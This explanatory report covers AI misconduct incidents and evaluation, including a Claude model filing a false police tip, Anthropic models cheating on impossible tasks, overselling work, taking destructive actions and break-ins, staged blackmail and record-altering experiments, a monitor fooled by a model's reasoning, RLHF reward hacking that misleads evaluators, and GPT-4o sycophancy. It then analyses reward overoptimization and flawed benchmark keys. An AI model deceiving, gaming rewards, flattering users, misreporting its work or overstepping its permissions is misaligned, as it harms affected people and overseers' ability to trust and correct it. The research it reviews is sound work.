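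According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model may have treated the page as practice material, in which case it showed poor judgement more than defiance. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the episode is weak evidence about systems that outperform experts.

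These cases don't show how common such conduct is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic didn't disclose how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs went wrong. The company was still reviewing transcripts when it published the report.

### Whether misconduct rises with ability

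Developers have evidence that their models are becoming better behaved. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in 2026, it called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card, records that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the less capable Opus 4.6. The testers wrote the beginning of the models' output, so these rates don't apply to normal use. In Anthropic's routine monitoring, fewer than one in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's outputs involved getting around a restriction, and fewer than one in 500,000 were clearly dishonest.

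The researcher at Redwood Research was sceptical, partly because Anthropic had also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favourably. Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, roughly the same rate as earlier models. Companies also work to improve the scores they report, so a better score may not mean better conduct elsewhere.

The researcher's strongest objection is that if models misbehave mostly on tasks near the limit of their abilities, each new generation will look better on a fixed set of tasks simply because it finds them easier. To see how large this effect could be, suppose every model cheats on 2% of the tasks it finds easy and 40% of those it finds hard, and a test has 100 tasks.

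| Model | Easy for it | Hard for it | Expected cases of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 50 | 21 |
| Newer | 90 | 10 | 5.8 |

The newer model's rate is almost three-quarters lower, even though its disposition is the same. Giving both models equally hard work would reveal this, but someone has to judge what is hard for each model. That judgment gets more difficult once the work is beyond what people can do.

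The objection explains some improvements better than others. It could account for a fall in false claims of completion, because a model that finishes the job has no unfinished work to misreport. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and the Redwood researcher attributed most of this to Opus 4.6's larger context window. The researcher also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, but had started giving it harder tasks around the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

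Conduct hasn't improved steadily from one model to the next. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic found it unusually prone to the faults behind the break-ins, and the company's pre-release tests hadn't indicated misconduct this severe. In a simulation modelled on the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

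This large improvement is hard to attribute to easier tasks, because the exercise had no legitimate solution for any model. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was cautious about assuming they would behave the same way on the real internet.

Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series, with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showing the least. Adding more exercises designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it further. This suggests that training explains part of the decline, which is consistent with the comparisons by the AI Security Institute and Gray Swan.

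None of these results shows that greater ability by itself makes models behave better or worse. But publishing the package took Mythos 5 well over a thousand steps, and a weaker model with the same disposition would probably have failed.

### Hostile goals

A model with a coherent hostile goal would pursue the same harmful end across different situations, even when no assigned task called for harm. Neither the Redwood account nor Anthropic's incident reports describes this. The models that oversold their work usually admitted it when asked. Mythos 5 did its damage while trying to solve the exercise, left the evidence in place, and mostly stopped once told plainly that the target was real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which predates Mythos 5, likewise concluded that the company's models had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, but acknowledged limited misalignment in particular contexts.

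Staged experiments have produced conduct that looks more hostile. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, where some blackmailed people or leaked secrets to competitors, often despite direct orders not to. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. At that point, Anthropic had seen nothing similar in real use. In July 2026 it described further scenarios in which models altered records or hid a code change, sometimes apparently to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. It has also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. These experiments show what models can do in conditions designed to draw out misconduct, but they don't establish that a model carries a goal from one situation to the next.

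The absence of such a goal from the incident logs is evidence, but it is limited because investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which can be misleading. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 log through a new automated monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor missed the incident because it took the model's talk of a simulation at face value. Redwood Research adds that if models were successfully hiding hostile goals, things would look much the same as if they had none. The best reason to doubt that today's models are hiding such goals is that they seem poor at concealment, and this reason will weaken if they get better at it.

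## How training on human approval can raise scores without raising quality

Redwood Research suspects that models learned to oversell their work because the graders in their training couldn't check it properly. RLHF, which trains models on people's approval, carries a similar risk. If people can't reliably tell good work from bad, a model can get higher ratings by doing better work or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

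Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 55%. It would rise to 65% if the model improved until 83% of its answers were correct, or if the model didn't improve but people began approving 60% of its wrong answers. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which happened.

### Correctness, ratings and the training reward

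Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities:

- True correctness is what the developer wants, such as an answer that is right or a program that works.
- Human ratings are the verdicts of real people, who usually have little time.
- The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human ratings. Developers need it because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much. It usually comes from a reward model, which is a model trained on earlier human ratings.

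People take shortcuts when they rate answers, so a rating may not reflect whether the answer is correct. Earlier research found that they approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small qualitative study, found that evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass.

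The training reward can differ from human ratings because a reward model learns from a limited number of examples. The model being trained may then produce outputs that score well but that no person would like. In one early case, a summarising program learned to write barely readable summaries that scored highly under an automatic scoring rule. Developers can catch such failures by reading a few outputs.

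A failure is harder to catch when the reward model has learned the same weaknesses that people have. If people are swayed by confident arguments, the reward model will probably score such arguments highly, and a model trained on those scores will become more persuasive to people. The training reward and human ratings then both rise, even though the answers are no more correct. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

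### An experiment with real evaluators

They chose two tasks on which they could establish correctness independently. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had determined the right answers. The other used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

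The researchers trained small open models with about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the "general" one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, and instead based the reward on how its evaluators worked. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than being correct did.

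The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to judge the QuALITY answers. Many of these judges were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training. The researchers used 250 questions for each task.

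| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose much more than their approval rate, which is possible only if they also rejected more of the correct answers. Training had therefore made the answers harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

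The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the case. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators.

Before the training, the QuALITY model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs written after training were more tangled and had fewer separate, named parts that make code easy to follow. On one problem, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The program written before training was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and its mistake was easy to find.

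As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than they had under the flawed reward. This suggests that the misleading outputs came from that reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original experiment's code and argued that it was not a fair test of ordinary RLHF. During training, the code cut each QuALITY passage to a few hundred tokens and never showed the passage to the reward model. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

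In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it. The reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

The programming task had a milder version of this fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

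Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases, QuALITY with the general reward model. With the original code, they reproduced the finding that the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then showed both models the full passage, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

They argue that a model must usually learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation to test whether people found the new model's wrong answers convincing.

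The critics also attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't support this. In a further run, they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern did not return, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. Each run took eight powerful processors about three days, and the critics didn't have the resources to test the two changes separately.

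Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real graders often can't read a long document before giving a verdict. The critics replied that the paper never mentions this. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but a reader could easily miss the significance of that. The paper describes its setup as standard practice, and the critics are right that a company would normally treat these faults as bugs.

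The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment reveals much about training on paid annotators' judgments, which is the more usual form of RLHF.

### How much of the result survives

The experiment is not good evidence that well-run RLHF makes models misleading, or that its percentages are typical. The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. But nobody has rerun the programming experiment, and its reward was a rule the researchers wrote rather than a model of human preferences.

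The human verdicts are still informative. Training on a reward that couldn't check the facts produced arguments that fooled people who had the passage in front of them, at least within a three-minute limit. Wen and colleagues hadn't told the model to deceive anyone or shown it examples of deception.

Using a grader that hasn't seen the passage is a mistake in ordinary training, but here it makes the experiment more relevant to superhuman systems, whose graders would also lack the knowledge to check their work. The comparison holds only partly, because a superhuman model would have that knowledge, whereas this model was mostly guessing. A better test would show the full passage to the model and hide it from the reward model. Neither team ran that test, so it remains unclear whether a model that could find the right answer would still learn to argue for wrong ones.

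### The mathematics of pushing a proxy too far

Even a fairly good reward model becomes less reliable as training optimizes more strongly for its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quickly this happens. The simplest method in the paper was best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the one with the highest reward model score is kept. A larger *n* means stronger selection.

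They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original distribution. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula, using natural logarithms:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward, compared with the original model's, closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

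Here *a* describes how quickly selection raises the reward at first, and *b* describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the reward is *d* − 0.1*d*². Its slope, 1 − 0.2*d*, reaches zero at *d* = 5, where the reward peaks at 2.5. The reward then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. At *d* = 10 the gain is zero, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the model's ordinary ones.

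| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True reward if *b* = 0.1 | True reward if *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| about 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 | 2.50 | 0 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 | −10 |

These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative, and nobody could generate enough answers to reach the last two rows. But with the worse reward model (right-hand column), the true reward already drops as the number of answers rises from 1,000 to 60,000. In the experiments, smaller reward models had a larger *b*. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

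They suggest two main reasons for the curve's shape, one of which is chance error. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, the highest-scoring answer probably has noise that raised its score. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, then when an answer scores 4 points above the mean, its true quality is on average only 2 points above the mean. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller but can't reverse them.

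The reversal probably happens because the reward model is scoring answers unlike any it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep rewarding length even when the extra text makes answers worse.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a slightly different curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with different values of *a* and *b*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

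If a developer periodically stops to collect fresh ratings and train a new reward model, the reinforcement learning formula implies an additional true reward of *bd* log *k* over *k* rounds. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point is a common precaution, but in these experiments it gave no better result than stopping earlier.

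Gao and colleagues used the score of a larger reward model as the "true" reward, *R*, because human ratings would have cost too much. Their formula therefore describes how the training reward diverges from human ratings, but doesn't cover how those ratings diverge from correctness. If people tend to approve confident errors, those errors count as successes in *R*, and real quality could start to fall while *R* is still rising.

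Larger models did not exploit the reward model any more than smaller ones, though the researchers compared only two sizes. They warned that this pattern might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### More ratings and biased ratings

Gao and colleagues found that more ratings helped, but they had no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If people have made *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

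√min(log *M*, *K*).

A developer who collects *M* comparisons learns about at most 2*M* different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *N* random answers is better than the average by only about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations. If this formula held exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. So once *K* is about as large as log *M*, the developer has learned all it can from the ratings, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

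Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in the peak reward. With their smallest reward model, however, a formula without the square root fitted almost equally well. The evidence that extra ratings bring rapidly diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A large reward model again supplied the ratings instead of people, so this work doesn't cover human error either.

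More ratings also can't correct a bias that the raters share. One such bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and prove that training increases it when answers that do this are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly.

In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a false belief scores one point more than every answer that corrects it. Training of strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^β. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time would agree 54% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 2 and 90% at β = 3. If the two kinds of answer scored the same, the rate would stay at 30% at any β, because training only amplifies a bias the raters already have.

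The effect is much smaller when the model started out rarely agreeing. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% at β = 1, but 17% at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible.

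Researchers can measure sycophancy in this sense only on questions where someone knows that the user is wrong. If nobody knows, raters may score an error that agrees with the user as highly as a correct answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, followed this pattern. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

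The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the new reward alone.

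Before the release, results on the company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive metrics over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

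By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the training had used. If that feedback favours agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up as soon as an answer appears, long before knowing whether the advice was good.

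The episode is better evidence about user feedback than about paid annotators, a distinction Chandna and colleagues draw. People could also recognise the fault, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. This should help catch faults in a model's manner, because experienced testers know what a good reply sounds like. It would help much less with a confident mistake in a subject where the model was more capable than the testers, because the reply might seem fine to them.

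## Scoring models against answers written by people

A rating depends on what someone thinks of an answer. Many tests avoid this by using an answer key, whose writers can take as much time as they need. A confident tone doesn't raise the score when the grader only compares the answer with the key. But the people who write keys also make mistakes, and these mistakes matter more as models improve.

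Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 940. A second model correctly answers 900 of the 940 questions where the key is right, and gives the key's wrong answer on 50 of the other 60. It scores 950 and ranks higher, although at most 910 of its answers are correct.

The same 60 errors would affect the ranking less if the models were weaker. A model that gets 60% of the sound questions right earns 564 points from them, and one that gets 70% right earns 658. The stronger model would win even if the weaker one matched all 60 errors in the key. Near the top of the scale, the gaps between models are smaller than the number of errors, so the ranking can depend on which model makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

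### Faulty physics tests

In 2026 the leading models were still getting low scores on advanced physics tests, while physicists who used them at work thought they were very capable. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, mostly from Yale University, look for the reason. They took six widely used tests and sorted the models' apparent errors into three kinds:

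- In a model error, the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong.
- In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the grader marks it wrong.
- In a benchmark error, the question or the key is defective.

One grader error involved the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the key gave √6*P*/18. These are equal, but a program that compared their written form gave the model no credit. One benchmark error was a multiple-choice question that asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving any distance or speed. Another was an answer key that gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The right answer was 2 − √2, but whoever wrote the key had made an arithmetic mistake in the last step.

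Three of the tests draw on published exercises and exams. The physicists examined 152 failures on these tests and attributed 148 to the test or the grader and four to the model. Experts wrote new questions for the other three tests, including HLE-Physics, the physics part of a large academic test called Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed.

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
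|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The second column is a reason for caution about the other two. On the first four tests, the physicists dropped flawed questions instead of repairing them, so the scores before and after cover different questions. They also examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Dropping questions a model has failed raises its score whether or not the questions were flawed.

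This effect is large enough to explain the whole rise on HLE-Physics. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those came from the 86 questions that the physicists dropped, the model would have scored 82% on the remaining 116, more than the 78.7% it actually scored. The case that the original score was too low therefore depends on whether the 86 questions were flawed.

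Physics PhD students made those judgements for the first four tests. They could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56. In 34 of these disagreements, one blamed the test and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one of them blamed the model. After a third review settled the disagreements, the final count was 12 model errors out of 250. Counting all 22 disputed cases as model errors would raise the total to at most 34, so the main finding would still hold.

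Nobody audited the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get right on these four tests. If the answer key was wrong for some of them and the model gave the same wrong answer, those questions still count toward its score.

CMT-Benchmark, a test of the theory of solids and liquids, provides cleaner evidence. Specialists checked all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered, and were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the answer key. They repaired 29 questions, mostly by correcting the key or adding an assumption needed to make the answer unique, and dropped one. The same grader marked the answers before and after the repairs, and the score still rose by 26 points.

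CritPt is harder to interpret because its official key isn't public, so the specialists had to solve the questions themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against their answers on 56 of the original, unrepaired questions, while the published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues think most of the gap comes from differences in grading, but they couldn't compare the two keys. They note that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt questions, after which a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 88.4%.

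The models did make some real mistakes. One HLE-Physics question asked for the sum of three numbers that the model had to derive first. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Even so, the original HLE-Physics score underestimated what the model could do at its best, because a lot of its correct work had been marked wrong.

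### Keys that reverse a ranking

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) contains a real case of the reversal in the opening example. The paper corrects a test in which a system picks the meaning of a word in a sentence from a dictionary's list. In one sentence, about talks that had gone on "for the past week", the answer key defined a week as seven days starting on a Sunday. Three lexicographers all chose the definition that allows the seven days to start at any time.

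The researchers started from a version of the test that other experts had corrected in 2022. They changed 211 more labels and removed 56 questions that the lexicographers could not settle. Then they scored the same predictions against all three versions of the answer key.

| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
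| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

SANDWiCH, a program built for this task, ranked first under the original key but was about 10 points behind under the corrected one. Its score also fell, so it must have been getting credit for matching some of the original key's mistakes, which it may have learned from its training data. Philippov and colleagues had a language model relabel a standard training set, then retrained three older programs on the new labels. All three improved, even when marked against the original key.

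The 2026 corrections favour language models, because the lexicographers saw a question only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed its label. This probably exaggerates GPT-5.5's gain from these corrections, but it can't explain most of the model's total gain. GPT-5.5 had already gained 6.4 of its 10.2 points under the 2022 key, which other people had made. Fable 5, which came out after the researchers had chosen the questions, gained nearly as much as GPT-5.5 from the 2026 corrections.

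Some of the disputed questions may have no single right answer. All three lexicographers chose the same meaning for only 35.5% of the questions they reviewed. When the researchers merged closely related meanings, the figure rose to 63.1%. A model whose answer to such a question differs from the answer key may still agree with another expert.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to search for wrong answer keys in seven tests, without asking experts to read every question. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the key, so if they are less likely to match it on a particular question, the key is probably wrong. A panel of language models judged the key to be wrong for 95% of the 200 questions that were most suspicious by this measure.

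This method assumes that strong models are right where they agree, and models also did the checking, so it would miss a mistake that they all share. If a trick question fooled only strong models, the key's correct answer would look like an error. Still, one reward model appears to have repeated a key's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 matched the key on 78% of the questions with suspected errors, while other reward models matched it on 38%. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the tests, or tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which.

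### Why hard tests collect bad keys

When the best models score almost perfectly on a test, its makers often build a harder one from questions that models still get wrong. This also selects for questions whose answer keys are wrong. In the example of 1,000 questions, a perfect model is marked wrong only on the 60 with wrong keys, so a new test made from the questions it failed would contain only those 60.

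Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that other researchers had relabelled from scratch. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. Scored against the original labels, all 66 image classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those images with a clear verdict, 61% were mislabelled. The 1,892 included roughly a fifth of all the mislabelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

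Humanity's Last Exam also kept questions that leading models had failed, which may help explain why the physicists found so many flaws in its physics questions. But such a filter doesn't always leave a test with more wrong answers. ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier had gotten wrong, has wrong labels on about 10% of its images, no more than ImageNet itself. Its filter let the classifier choose among only some of ImageNet's categories, and people then picked out clear images of a single object.

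People could check the labels on photographs because they can recognise most of the objects shown. When models outperform the experts who would check the answers, a question that every model "fails" could be too hard for the models or have a wrong reference answer, and the experts may not be able to tell which.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Researchers can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than people even if nobody knows the correct answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a method for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where several people (annotators) have labelled every item. The method puts an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

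The limit on annotators' accuracy comes from how often they agree. Let *pᵢ* be the unknown share of items that annotator *i* labels correctly, and *aᵢⱼ* the share to which annotators *i* and *j* give the same label.

1. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so *aᵢⱼ* is at least the share of items on which both are right.
2. If one annotator is at least as likely to be right on items that the other gets right, both are right on at least *pᵢpⱼ* of the items. So *aᵢⱼ* ≥ *pᵢpⱼ*.
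3. Each annotator always agrees with themselves, so *aᵢᵢ* = 1, which is at least *pᵢ*².
4. The average of *pᵢpⱼ* over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, is the square of the average accuracy.

The average accuracy is therefore at most

*U* = √(mean of *aᵢⱼ* over all pairs, self-pairs included).

Suppose ten annotators agree with one another 80% of the time. They form 100 ordered pairs, 10 of which pair an annotator with themselves, so the mean agreement is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.80)/100 = 0.82. The square root of this is 0.906, so the average annotator is right at most 90.6% of the time.

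The lower limit for the model's accuracy is its agreement with the majority label. The majority can be wrong, but if the model is right whenever it departs from a mistaken majority, marking it against the majority understates its accuracy. A model that agrees with the majority on 92% of the items would then be right at least 92% of the time, which is above the 90.6% required to pass.

With only three annotators and the same 80% agreement, the mean is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.80)/9 = 0.867 and *U* rises to 0.931. The same model no longer passes, though it may be just as good, because self-pairs now make up a third of all pairs and loosen the limit.

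These calculations treat the measured agreement as exact, but a limited number of items leaves some room for chance. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues subtract a margin *t* from the model's agreement, *L*, and add a margin *s* to *U*², choosing them so that the two limits just meet:

*L* − *t* = √(*U*² + *s*).

With *N* items, the confidence that the model is better is then at least

1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*²) − *e*^(−2*Nt*²).

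In the example with ten annotators, *s* = 0.0105 and *t* = 0.0087 are close to the best choice. With 10,000 items, the confidence is 1 − 0.11 − 0.22 = 0.67, and with 50,000 it is above 0.99. A lead of 1.5 points over the limit therefore needs a very large test to support it.

The method shows only that the model is better than the average annotator. The majority answer from the same ten people could be more accurate than the model's, and so could a specialist's.

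### When the model shares the annotators' mistakes

The model's lower limit depends on an assumption about the items that the majority gets wrong. On the items that the majority gets right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. The difference comes entirely from the rest:

accuracy − agreement = (share of items on which the majority is wrong and the model is right) − (share on which the model repeats the majority's mistake).

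If the model repeats the majority's mistakes more often than it corrects them, its true accuracy is lower than its agreement with the majority, and the proof fails. The second model in the opening example repeated 50 of the key's mistakes and corrected at most 10, so it answered at least 40 fewer questions correctly than its score indicated.

A failure like this can produce a false certificate. Suppose that on 50 of every 1,000 items, six of the ten annotators make the same mistake and four are right. On the other 950 items, each annotator is right 90.4% of the time, independently of the others, and those who are wrong give different wrong answers. Pairs of annotators still agree 80% of the time on average, so *U* remains 0.906. The average annotator is right on 87.9% of all items.

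Suppose a model repeats all 50 of the majority's mistakes and is right on 870 of the other 950 items. It passes because it agrees with the majority 92% of the time, but it is right on only 87% of the items, slightly worse than the average annotator. A larger test would make this false result look more certain, because the confidence formula accounts only for random variation.

Xu and colleagues found that their assumption held on pictures of coloured shapes, where the task was to name the most common colour or shape and the right answer could be found by counting. When the people's label for the most common shape was wrong, the better of two models was right 89.5% of the time. But the researchers had trained these models on other computer-generated pictures whose contents they knew, so the models could not have learned people's mistakes.

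They then applied the method to language models trained on human labels, for which the assumption is most doubtful. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. SemBERT agreed with the majority of five annotators on 91.9% of 10,000 items, and the researchers reported a confidence of 0.9999 that it was better than the average annotator. To calculate that confidence, they left self-pairs out of *U*, which lowered the limit from 0.904 to 0.879. The lower limit is a good approximation when there are many annotators, but with five it is guaranteed only if they are all equally accurate. Using 0.904 in the same formula gives a confidence of about 0.7.

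Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions. This is good advice for most tasks, and a few hundred answers could reveal whether a model tends to repeat its annotators' mistakes. The advice is hard to follow when the answers would have to come from the same annotators, or from experts who make the same mistakes.

### How human baselines go wrong

Most claims of superhuman performance rest on a human baseline: researchers give some people all or part of the test and compare their score with the model's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined these comparisons on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best programs had outscored people. Its criticisms concern the human scores, so the enormous improvement in models since then doesn't resolve them.

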